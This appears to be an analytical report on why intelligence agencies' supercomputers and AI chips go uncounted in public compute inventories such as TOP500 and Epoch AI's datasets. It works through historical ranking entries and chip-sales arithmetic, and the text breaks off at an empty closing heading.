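# Classified intelligence supercomputing and the gaps it leaves in public counts of national compute

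## What intelligence agencies compute, and how computing capacity is counted

Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, produces it in the United States. Britain has GCHQ, and most large states have a similar agency. These agencies have run some of the world's largest computers since the early Cold War, and most of the machines are not on any current public list.

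That gap now matters outside the intelligence world because governments and researchers have begun counting computers to assess capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). AI needs enormous amounts of computing capacity ("compute"), and anyone who wants to compare countries' AI capacity, or to limit it by agreement, needs a baseline, which is an initial count against which to measure later changes or limits. One part of such a baseline is state-held AI compute, meaning AI-capable computing that a government owns or has dedicated to its exclusive use. Uncounted capacity is computing that exists but that a given inventory omits or credits to someone other than its real user. Its size depends on the evidence, what the agencies' machines do, the unit of measurement and whose machines they are.

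### Breaking codes, sorting traffic, running models

The NSA describes signals intelligence as "the collection, processing, and analysis of communications or other data". Its *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* lists foreign communications, radars and weapons systems among the sources. It also mentions that codes protect much of the material and that its volume and speed keep increasing, two difficulties that bear directly on computing.

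Cryptanalysis is the recovery of an encrypted message's content or key without being given the key. The crudest method is to try every key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, used keys of 56 bits (ones and zeros), so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit in San Francisco, publicly demonstrated a machine it had built for less than $250,000 to search them. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998), an ordinary personal computer started the search on a large array of custom chips and periodically checked them for promising keys. Such chips, each designed for one kind of task, are called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs).

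The machine tested 88 billion keys a second. Searching the full set at that rate takes about nine and a half days, and an average search takes half of that. EFF found its key after 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the set. Six months later the same machine joined nearly 100,000 PCs on the Internet, and EFF's *Cracking DES* gives their combined speed as 245 billion keys a second. If the custom machine was still running at its old rate, it was as fast as more than 50,000 of those PCs combined.

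Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key. Trying every 128-bit key on the EFF machine would take about 10^20 years, and a machine a billion times faster would still need over a hundred billion years, so no agency can break modern encryption by buying enough hardware to try all the keys. Hardware becomes useful when a mathematical weakness in a cipher shortens the search. If a weakness cut the search to 2^70 trials, one EFF machine would need about 425 years, and a thousand would need about five months. An agency that has found such a weakness can use nearly any amount of equipment.

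Code-breaking is no longer only a matter for intelligence agencies. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the leading AI laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. VandeHei names no source for this and does not say how much compute would be enough, so the article supports a link between code-breaking and machine size but does not help estimate either.

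A system that sorts intercepted traffic has to keep up with the link, because it loses data if it falls behind, whereas a slow key search only finishes late. The rate of arrival therefore sets the minimum size of the system. A fiber-optic link that carries 100 gigabits a second delivers 1.08 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and storing everything from that link for a month would take 32 petabytes. If a server can search one gigabyte a second, the link keeps thirteen servers busy around the clock, and a thousand such links keep 12,500 busy. These are round illustrative figures, not estimates of any agency's intake. David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference, "Volume has always been a problem," according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). He expected AI tools to speed up evaluations that now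 take analysts days or weeks.

Running AI models is the newest of the three jobs, at least at its present scale, though the NSA has used AI in some form for decades. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes AI as especially valuable for finding overlooked intercepts. In 2026 the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber-operations force, set up a joint task force to deploy commercial models faster on their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

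A language model needs far more computation than a filter to process the same text. The usual rule of thumb is about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads, or 200 billion operations a token for a model with 100 billion parameters. If the link above carried only plain text, at four bytes a token, that model would need about 5 × 10^25 operations to read one day of it. So models mostly have to work on what simpler filters let through, and the number of AI chips an agency needs depends heavily on how much that is.

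### Units of capacity

The usual measure of computing speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation, and its precision is the number of bits it occupies. Scientific simulation generally needs 64 bits, while AI can use 16 or 8. Chips built for AI do many more operations per second at these lower precisions than at 64 bits, so a FLOP/s figure means little unless its precision is stated. The common multiples are the petaflop/s (10^15 operations per second) and the exaflop/s (10^18).

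The best-known public ranking, the TOP500, uses 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the list began in 1993, comes out twice a year and ranks machines by LINPACK, a benchmark that times the solution of a large set of linear equations. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* sets the operation count at about two-thirds of n^3 for n equations and prohibits lower-precision shortcuts. Ten million equations take about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, and the machine's speed is that count divided by the solution time. The list prints this measured speed, Rmax, beside the theoretical peak, Rpeak.

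Two current machines, LineShine in Shenzhen and the American El Capitan, show how much the choice of test matters. LineShine took first place in June 2026, and TOP500 published its scores. El Capitan's figures come from *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian report by Открытые системы on the November list.

| Test | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| LINPACK, 64-bit | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.809 exaflop/s |
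| HPL-MxP, mixed precision | 7.92 exaflop/s | 16.7 exaflop/s |
| HPCG, 64-bit, limited mainly by memory | 0.022 exaflop/s | 0.017 exaflop/s |

HPL-MxP does most of its arithmetic at low precision and then refines the answer. El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine on that test, though it is slower on LINPACK. LineShine's general-purpose processors lack dedicated low-precision hardware, so lowering the precision speeds it up only 3.6 times, compared with about nine times for El Capitan. No single conversion factor therefore turns a LINPACK score into AI capacity. Even at its mixed-precision speed, El Capitan would need more than five weeks to process the day of text in the example above. HPCG solves equations in which fetching data from memory takes most of the time, and both machines run it at about a hundredth of their LINPACK speed. Traffic sorting also moves a lot of data for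 each calculation, so a LINPACK score is probably a poor guide to performance on that work too.

Counts of AI chips use another unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip that the AI industry bought in large numbers. The research group Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit figure instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

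The unit is convenient, but it is based on specifications rather than measured work, and not everyone who counts AI hardware uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, uses 16-bit FLOP/s. The ratios between units also change over time. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. A conversion between the two that was right at the start of that year was therefore off by a factor of about 1.8 by the end.

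Computing capacity can also be measured in electrical power, which does not depend on numerical precision. Facility power is all the electricity a data center can draw, and IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment. The two are easy to confuse, and doing so can cause serious errors. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. Working out the number of chips from even a correct megawatt figure requires knowing which chips they are.

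Cryptanalysis makes computing capacity harder to count because some of its hardware does no floating-point arithmetic. DES encryption, for example, only shuffles and substitutes bits. EFF's array of custom chips would have added nothing to a LINPACK score and had no value in H100-equivalents, yet it searched for DES keys faster than tens of thousands of general-purpose computers. A hall of key-search ASICs could draw as much power as LineShine, 42.2 megawatts, and contribute zero FLOP/s. This uncounted capacity might be very important to the agency that had it, but it could not run a language model and would not belong in a count of state-held AI compute. An estimate of the agencies' total computing capacity therefore can't be used as an estimate of their AI capacity.

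### Whose machines they are

An agency can own its machines and keep them in its own building. NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013) announced such a center, which the agency would run itself, at Fort Meade, Maryland. Leased capacity here means machines that the agency owns but keeps in someone else's building. Rented capacity means a company's machines that the agency pays to use.

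Contracts do not always fit the labels neatly. In 2021 the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise won a ten-year, $2 billion contract to supply the NSA with high-performance computing as a service. According to HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise wins $2B GreenLake contract with the National Security Agency* (2021), HPE builds and manages the system in a data center owned by a third company, QTS. This capacity is rented, but it would be leased if the NSA had bought the same servers and put them in the same hall. The computing would be identical, but an inventory of government property would include the servers only if the NSA had bought them.

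The classified cloud raises the same problem on a larger scale. US intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks, according to a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The data centers behind the classified cloud are physically separate from those that serve ordinary customers. Amazon runs the service, but only the government uses it, so its capacity counts as state-held compute under the definition given earlier. That does not make it the NSA's capacity, because the CIA and other agencies share the classified networks.

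Suppose a government owns 20,000 H100-equivalents in its own buildings and 5,000 in a leased hall, has exclusive use of 40,000 in a classified cloud, and uses another 10,000 on an ordinary commercial cloud. A survey of government buildings would find 20,000, a register of government property 25,000, a count of everything under exclusive government use 65,000, and a count of everything the government uses 75,000. All four counts are correct, so a baseline has to specify one and use it consistently. Otherwise, a government could reduce its declared stock by changing a contract.

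For a baseline meant to track what a state can do, leaving out a data center that only the state may use seems a worse error than including it. The argument for the narrower counts is that a customer does not control a rented service the way an owner controls a machine. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during an export-control dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). However, the agency lost access to a model, not hardware, and the same article notes that "access" can mean anything from a service the company controls to a copy inside a government environment.

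### Three ways to go uncounted

Outsiders may not know that a machine exists. They cannot give a current example, but the EFF machine suggests how easy it is to hide code-breaking hardware. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, observed at the time that "vast Internet collaborations cannot be concealed", whereas key-search machines like EFF's can be.

Other machines are known to exist, but their capacity is not public. The NSA announced that its center at Fort Meade would have 600,000 square feet, including 70,000 for computers, and was scheduled for completion in 2016. The announcement did not include the machines' names or speeds. Outsiders know where the building is but cannot give its capacity in FLOP/s.

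Finally, a public inventory may already include the machine under a company's name. Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, so chips in a classified Amazon data center would appear as Amazon's. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate Epoch AI dataset on who uses compute, but that dataset covers only the leading AI developers. Compute used by Chinese agencies cannot be identified either, because Epoch AI's "China" category groups purchases by Chinese companies and does not indicate government ownership.

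The correction differs from case to case. Chips that an inventory lists under Amazon are already in the world total, so they should be reassigned from Amazon to intelligence agencies, not counted twice. An Nvidia chip in an unmeasured government building is probably also in the total if the total comes from sales figures, but it would not appear on a list of named supercomputers. A key-search ASIC that an agency designed for itself would be in neither the total nor the list.

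## Evidence from public supercomputer rankings since 1993

The TOP500 listed the NSA by name from 1993 until 1998, and anonymous US government machines ranked high on it long after that. Unlike most other evidence on classified computing, these entries give a speed, in the same unit used for every other machine of the time. However, most of them do not identify an agency.

### From "National Security Agency" to "Government"

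The NSA's fastest listed computer ranked fourth in the world on the first TOP500 list, in June 1993. It was a CM-5 from Thinking Machines Corporation, with 512 processors and a LINPACK speed of 30.4 gigaflop/s (a gigaflop/s is 10^9 operations per second, here always at 64 bits). TOP500's *National Security Agency*, a page that collects the agency's entries, shows two systems on that first list, six from June 1994 to June 1995, and one, at rank 491, in June 1998, the last list to name the agency.

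The NSA's fall in the ranking is a poor guide to its capacity. TOP500 records show that its CM-5 dropped from 4th place to 83rd in four years with the same score, as faster computers entered the list. The only machine newer than 1995 listed under the agency's name is a 12-processor server from 1996 that ran at 5 gigaflop/s. Taken at face value, the named entries would suggest that the agency had nearly stopped buying supercomputers.

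The machines listed under the NSA's name probably understate its computing power, because other machines are listed only as "Government". In the top hundred of June 1997 (TOP500, 1997), five American machines had no owner more specific than "Government" or "Government Agency". The fastest was a Cray T3E in sixth place. Together the five reached about 410 gigaflop/s, more than 13 times the speed of the CM-5 that was the only machine in the top hundred under the NSA's name. Some or all of the five may have belonged to the NSA. However, the lists used both labels for years, so "Government" was not simply a new name for the agency. An anonymous government CM-5 with 128 processors was on the list by June 1994, and the November 1995 list in *TOP500 Supercomputer Sites* (Dongarra, Meuer and Strohmaier, 1995) includes a classified Intel machine in Washington, DC.

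By November 1997 an anonymous Cray was the second-fastest computer in the world. The Los Angeles Times' *THE Top 10 Computing Powerhouses* listed its owner as "U.S. government", with a footnote that its location was classified. A year later such machines ranked second and third, at 892 and 815 gigaflop/s, according to a copy of the list on the Russian website Parallel.ru. Their combined score was higher than that of ASCI Red, the nuclear-weapons computer in first place. Nine of the top hundred were unnamed, classified US government machines, with a combined score of 2.5 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second).

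In June 2000 there were still two of them in the top ten. The list did not attribute them to a specific agency, as Daukantas noted in *U.S. government owns seven of the 10 fastest computers*. Parallel.ru shows that they were the same two Crays, by then seventh and tenth. Press reports also counted the classified machines on the whole list:

| List | US government machines | Of these, classified |
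|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | 75 | 22 |
| November 2000 | 75 | 17 |
| June 2001 | 85 | 30 |

*Energy holds supercomputing high ground* (Daukantas, 2000) gives the June 2000 figures, and GCN's *U.S. government has world's six fastest computers* (2000) gives the November figures. The 2001 figures also come from Daukantas. The number of classified machines nearly doubled in seven months. The increase could reflect new purchases, new labels on old machines, or a manufacturer reporting more of its sales.

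The word "classified" also covers machines outside the intelligence agencies. Daukantas used it for the Energy Department's three weapons-simulation computers, and it appears in the November 1998 list for a machine at the White Sands missile range and another at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The total of the anonymous entries is therefore a rough upper limit on the intelligence agencies' share of the listed machines, rather than an estimate of it, and it sets no limit on what they had off the list.

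The anonymous entries became less prominent after 2001. One Cray from that year stayed on the TOP500 list until June 2005, when it ranked 500th. TOP500's *Government Classified* page lists seven HP clusters from November 2005 to June 2012, the fastest of which reached 67 teraflop/s and never ranked above 152nd. The page omits another "Government Classified" cluster, from November 2007, which TOP500 records separately.

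Anonymous American government machines continued to appear after that label ended in June 2012. TOP500's *Government* page lists an anonymous American cluster from June 2013 to June 2015. TOP500's *November 2014* (2014) shows a much larger machine, a 3.57-petaflop/s Cray at an undisclosed US government site, entering at number 10. A year later, the list included two identical machines of this type, at ranks 15 and 16 (TOP500, 2015). Each contained Nvidia graphics processors, forerunners of today's AI chips, and drew 1.5 megawatts. Together with two more unnamed government machines, at ranks 20 and 38, they had a combined speed of 12 petaflop/s, about a third of the speed of the Chinese machine in first place.

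In November 2007, a Swedish "Government Agency" took fifth place on the TOP500 list with an HP cluster that ran LINPACK at 102.8 teraflop/s. The cluster stayed on the list until November 2010. Its owner may well have been an intelligence agency, but the list does not identify it, and HP's press release (HP, 2007) mentions only "a Swedish government agency". A longer version of the release at TechPowerUp adds that the cluster had 2,128 servers, of which only 1,716 were used in the test. If speed rose in proportion to the number of servers, the whole cluster could do about 127 teraflop/s, and the list left out about a fifth of its capacity.

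### The 1995 estimate for Fort Meade

TOP500 (1996) tried to estimate how much computing the NSA had in one place by adding up the LINPACK scores of the machines at each site. The report drew on the November 1995 list, according to TOP500's *The Aims*. It ranked the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade third with 156.471 gigaflop/s, behind Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory (184.409) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (159.9) and just ahead of Los Alamos (155.4).

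Three decimal places suggest a measurement, but the authors were guessing at part of the inventory. They had no direct information about the agency's computers, according to TOP500's *National Security Agency, Fort Meade, Maryland* (1996). They did believe that the largest Cray T3D ever built, with 1,024 processors, was there. Its score is known from the ordinary TOP500 lists, so it is possible to reconstruct the total:

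| Machine | LINPACK speed, gigaflop/s |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines CM-5, 512 processors | 30.4 |
| Cray C916 | 13.7 |
| Intel XP/S10 | 4.3 |
| Intel XP/S8 | 3.4 |
| Cray J916 | 2.2 |
| Cray Y-MP8 | 2.1 |
| Subtotal, machines listed under the NSA's name | 56.1 |
| Cray T3D, 1,024 processors, listed as "Government" | 100.5 |
| Total | 156.6 |

The result matches the published figure to within rounding, but only four NSA systems were on the November 1995 list. The four fastest in the table add up to 51.8 gigaflop/s, which would make the total about 152. The published figure may include two machines that had already dropped off the list, or the last 4 gigaflop/s may come from something else. Either way, the T3D accounts for nearly two-thirds of the estimate.

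The evidence for the T3D was indirect. Someone had run the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a set of test programs from NASA, on a 1,024-processor T3D before it went to a "classified" site. The results are good evidence that the machine existed and that its buyer was secret, but they do not show that the buyer was the NSA. According to CIO (2015), the machine was fourth on the June 1995 list, at an undisclosed government facility, and remained on the list until 2001. CIO joked that the facility was "almost certainly not the NSA, of course". The public count therefore already included the machine's capacity, though it did not name the owner.

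Fort Meade ranks third if the T3D is attributed to it. Without that machine, the site has 56 gigaflop/s, less than any of the other fourteen sites the report describes, the lowest of which is Nagoya University with 58.5. TOP500 (1995) put the total for all 500 systems at 4,785 gigaflop/s, so Fort Meade's share is 3.3 percent with the T3D and 1.2 percent without it. The report concedes that its count of machines might be inaccurate but calls the NSA "definitely a TOP10 site". The tenth site it describes had 83.7 gigaflop/s, so that claim must also have rested on the T3D, or on unpublished information.

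I would be a mistake to read the 3.3 percent as the NSA's share of the world's computing, even if the attribution is right.

 It covers one site, and both the numerator and the denominator leave out whatever nobody reported.

### Gunter Ahrendt's list

Another list from the same period included a second NSA site. Gunter Ahrendt, who posted from the University of Western Australia, ranked the world's computing sites and updated the ranking as news came in. May (1994), in *NSA and CSS Computer Resources*, forwarded the top of the July 1994 edition to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts. Ahrendt rated sites in multiples of the speed of a one-processor Cray Y-MP on one of the NASA benchmarks. Fort Meade ranked second in the world at 196.1, behind the same Japanese laboratory at 380.82, and an NSA site in Dallas ranked fourth at 142.08.

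Ahrendt's list and the TOP500, both compiled carefully by outsiders at nearly the same time, place Fort Meade among the leading sites but differ on which machines it had. Both include the 512-processor CM-5. Ahrendt also lists seven Cray C916s for the agency, three at Fort Meade and four in Dallas, while the TOP500 has only one under the NSA's name. At the TOP500's score of 13.7 gigaflop/s each, the other six would add 82 gigaflop/s, more than the combined total of all the machines the TOP500 ever listed under that name. Some of the six may be among the TOP500's anonymous entries. Ahrendt's list has neither of the Intel machines in the table above.

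The last line of Ahrendt's Fort Meade entry lists a machine called "NSA SMPP-2/2M", apparently a special-purpose design due in late 1996, with a rating of 7,407.05 and a question mark. The question mark meant Ahrendt had guessed the rating from a ratio of peak speeds instead of using a benchmark result. Ahrendt wisely left the machine out of the site's total. The 13 sites in May's extract total only about 1,687, and including the machine would have multiplied Fort Meade's rating by almost 39. Even if the guess was ten times too high, the machine alone would have had nearly twice the rating of the top site in the world.

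Peak speed is a weak basis for comparing a special-purpose machine with general-purpose ones, because the special-purpose machine may be unable to run the benchmark used in the rankings. Any estimate of hidden capacity that includes such a machine's peak speed depends almost entirely on that figure, however careful the rest of the count is.

### Why machines go unlisted

In the 1990s a computer could get onto the TOP500 without its owner's help. TOP500 said the list covered commercially available systems "known to us", and if its compilers had no result for a model, they used the score of the next smaller one they had. The November 1998 list gives the same score, 117.9 gigaflop/s, for three 268-processor T3Es, one in France, one in San Diego and one at an unnamed government site. Three separate test runs would hardly have produced identical results, so the score must have been for the model.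 This probably explains why so many classified machines were on the early lists, since a manufacturer could report a sale without naming the customer.

The current rules rely on submissions, and TOP500 (2026) asks for the manufacturer, installation site, location and field of application, among other things. The list's compilers check a random sample of entries by asking submitters to put them in touch with the site, which a secret site would be unlikely to welcome. They may also exclude machines that are not general-purpose, meaning that they cannot solve a range of scientific problems. A hall of key-search chips would fail that condition, and it could not run LINPACK anyway.

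The TOP500 test is not much of a burden. LineShine solved about 37.6 million equations for its entry, according to the June 2026 list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026). That is 3.6 × 10^22 operations by the TOP500's formula, or roughly four and a half hours at the machine's measured speed, not counting preparation. An intelligence agency with an ordinary supercomputer could spare that time, but it has little to gain from a public score, which a university or national laboratory can use to attract staff and funding.

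Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the list, told New Scientist in 2022, "If they don't send it in it doesn't get entered." Slashdot's *Are the World's Most Powerful Supercomputers Operating In Secret?* quotes the article at length. Dongarra made the same point to the South China Morning Post about Chinese machines that never ran the benchmark.

Simon McIntosh-Smith, a supercomputing researcher at the University of Bristol, went further in the New Scientist article, saying that some American security agencies "have things that would put them at the top". This was a strong claim, since the first machine on the list passed one exaflop/s that year. The World Economic Forum's *These are the world's top 10 fastest supercomputers* (2022) repeats the remark from New Scientist, so it adds no support. McIntosh-Smith knows the field, but he named no machine and gave no speed. His remark is an informed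 opinion that large unlisted machines exist, but it can't be used to estimate their computing power.

A supercomputer's absence from the list does not mean it is secret. McIntosh-Smith's example was Blue Waters, a well-known academic supercomputer at the University of Illinois that was never entered. Companies also leave machines off the list. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that by 2025 the AI company xAI had a cluster, Colossus, with 200,000 AI chips and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. That is seven times LineShine's power draw, yet Colossus is not in the ranking. A search for classified machines based on gaps in the TOP500 would mostly find commercial ones.

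The 68th and latest edition, published on November 16, 2026, had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the top ten had not changed since June (TOP500, 2026). The United States had 162 systems on the June list, Japan 44, Germany 41 and China 30, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). These counts reflect owners' willingness to take part as well as capacity. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) described the list as the machines that "happened to submit" results. LineShine, the current leader, was absent until its owners submitted a score and it entered the June 2026 list in first place, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

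## Evidence from today's counts of AI chips and data centers

The newer inventories of AI hardware do not depend on owners' submissions. Epoch AI compiles two main kinds. One lists large machines that someone has written about, and the other starts from manufacturers' chip sales and works out who bought the chips. Most of an intelligence agency's AI chips are probably missing from the lists but included in the sales figures, under another owner's name or in a category called "Other".

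### Lists of large machines

The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips at one site. Epoch AI found candidates by running automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and using a language model to extract machine names from the articles. It added machines from the TOP500, a set of AI speed tests called MLPerf, and marketplaces that rent out chips, then searched by hand for each machine's chips, owner and location. By early 2025, the dataset contained 726 AI supercomputers, 501 of them from 2019 or later.

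To be listed, a cluster needs AI chips on a single campus and at least 1 percent of the theoretical performance of the largest cluster known when it started up. For clusters newer than 2024, the minimum is fixed at 1,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that an H100, with its share of the servers and network, draws about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power, so a cluster of 1,000 draws about 1.5 megawatts. An agency that spread 10,000 H100s evenly over a dozen secure sites would have no cluster large enough to list, even if it published all the details.

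The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025, a range the researchers got by comparing their total with estimates of chip production and sales. It included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest AI training runs and half of Meta's capacity, but none of Apple's. The researchers thought they had probably covered governments much better than companies, because "governments tend to be much more transparent about their projects".

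That is fair to national laboratories and universities, which announce their machines and often enter them in the TOP500, but it does not fit an intelligence agency. The dataset draws mainly on company announcements, TOP500 entries and well-known AI models, and a secret machine would normally appear in none of them. An anonymous TOP500 entry could still be included. The minimum for clusters from before 2017 is 10^16 operations per second at any precision. The unnamed government Cray of 2014 ran 64-bit LINPACK at 3.57 × 10^15, so it would qualify if its low-precision peak was about three times that.

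The paper is probably right about the public sector as a whole, even if its dataset includes almost none of the intelligence agencies' machines. The American machines in the dataset came to 850,000 H100-equivalents, about 75 percent of the total, which puts the total near 1.13 million. Public owners had about 15 percent, or 170,000. If the dataset includes every government and university machine that anyone has publicized, secret government machines would have to add another 680,000 H100-equivalents for coverage of the public sector to be as low as 20 percent, and 1.5 million for it to be 10 percent. The smaller figure is more than three times the size of Colossus, the largest cluster known at the time, and that much hardware would have cost about $24 billion at Colossus's estimated hardware cost per chip.

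El Capitan, the largest public-sector machine in the dataset, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, or roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents. A secret machine as powerful as El Capitan would have raised the known public-sector total by a quarter.

The dataset is best known for its finding that companies' share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and the rest has mixed ownership. Secret machines could hardly reverse that trend. To bring the private share back to 40 percent, everyone else would need one and a half times as much capacity as all companies combined. Even if the dataset covers as much as 20 percent of private capacity, they would need 6.8 million H100-equivalents, or 34 machines the size of Colossus. Its creators suspect that the dataset understates the shift, since companies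 publish less about their machines than public owners do.

However, the shares describe ownership, and "public" includes universities. A machine that a contractor owns but only the NSA uses would count as private. Public bodies can also use private machines through cloud services, according to the paper. The public share therefore fell much further than governments' access to computing, which may not have fallen at all.

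The growth rates are also hard to apply to an agency. Epoch AI found that the total capacity of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and that of private clusters by 2.7. From 2019 to 2025, an agency's cluster would grow 34-fold at the public rate and 387-fold at the private rate. The public rate comes from laboratories and universities that publish, and there is no particular reason to expect a signals-intelligence agency to buy at the same pace.

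For many planned sites, the only published figure is electrical power, so Epoch AI uses it to estimate the number of chips. It estimates that a 300-megawatt data center planned by the cloud company Nebius in New Jersey will hold 150,000 Nvidia chips, or 380,000 H100-equivalents. This is reasonable because Nebius has said it will use only Nvidia chips there. Applying the same ratio to a 60-megawatt hall of key-search chips would give 76,000 H100-equivalents when the correct figure is zero.

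Epoch AI also surveys the largest AI data centers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the survey had more than 60 sites by July 2026, some still under construction. Their combined capacity was about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the AI compute deployed worldwide, so the average site has about 200,000 H100-equivalents. An agency could run a facility a tenth of that size, which would be large for government computing but still far smaller than the sites such a survey is meant to find.

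Official analysts use the same data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch AI's clusters by country and told readers to treat the Chinese totals as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters. The American totals should carry the same warning, since outsiders cannot verify secret American machines either, and the Federal Reserve's chart is no more complete on this point than the data behind it.

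### From chip sales to owners

Estimates based on sales don't depend on publicity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the major designers have delivered, mainly from their revenue and average prices, and converts them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a second dataset, launched in April, that divides those chips among owners. It assigns chips designed by Google and Amazon to those companies, and Huawei's chips to a single category for Chinese customers.

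Assigning Nvidia's chips to owners takes more work. The company has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21 percent of the total in 2024 and Meta about 11 percent. It then checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending, allowing for the discounts that very large buyers get. It puts chips that it cannot assign to anyone in "Other". If an agency bought Nvidia servers through an ordinary supplier, Nvidia's revenue would include the purchase, and the chips would go into "Other".

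Outsiders need an owner's disclosures to count its chips accurately, as the example of CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, shows. CoreWeave reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI derived the power per chip from the growth in those figures. For 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power, which reached 850 megawatts by December. From that and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation. As a check, Epoch AI applied the ratio of computing to power at an OpenAI data center in Texas and got 734,000. Outsiders may have neither the power figure nor the mix of chips for a secret site.

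Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American owners, are often called hyperscalers. Epoch AI put their combined share at 71 percent at the end of 2025, and Chinese customers had just over 5 percent. The total sold by then was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It is then possible to work out how much is left for everyone else:

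| End of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Total sold | 20.0 |
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 |
| Chinese customers, official sales | 1.0 |
| Left for everyone else | 4.8 |
| CoreWeave, including chips not yet installed | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 0.12 |
| Owners without a figure | 3.3 |

The figures for Nvidia alone give a similar answer. Its chips make up a little over 60 percent of the total, or about 12 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI attributes roughly a quarter of that, about 3 million, to owners it does not list.

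If the estimates are right, agencies outside China owned at most about 3.3 million H100-equivalents in commercial AI chips at the end of 2025. They almost certainly owned far less, because most of that total belongs to identifiable firms. Epoch AI lists the main groups of owners as smaller AI cloud companies, mostly company-owned projects supported by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and research organizations such as the US national laboratories, but it does not list intelligence agencies.

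Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies may own most of the unlisted Nvidia compute. But CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 such companies in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 had less than 0.85 million H100-equivalents in total, and the owners of most of the unlisted compute would have to include many even smaller firms or firms in other regions. Government-supported projects accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. That would be on the order of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, given that the world's stock tripled that year, though the same cloud companies run many of these projects.

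Smuggled chips also account for some of the remainder. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in violation of US export controls. It assumes that none of these came from chips bought by the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so subtracting them from the 3.3 million leaves between 1.7 and 3 million. Agencies could easily hold a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents within that range. They could hold two million only if smuggling was near the low end of the estimate and the cloud companies, businesses, universities and laboratories without their own figures owned surprisingly few.

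The remainder is also very sensitive to errors in the other figures, because it is a small difference between large numbers. If the hyperscalers' true share was 70 percent instead of 71, the remainder would grow by 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the capacity of El Capitan. The estimates are far less precise than that. Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure, and Epoch is least confident in its figures for Amazon's chips. An agency could double its holdings of AI chips, and outsiders could not detect the change in "Other".

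Not all of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. If the delay was the same for all buyers, 3.8 million or 2.9 million of the 4.8 million H100-equivalents sold outside the hyperscalers and China were in operation. An upper limit on what agencies could run would have to use these figures instead of the number sold.

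### The totals in late 2026

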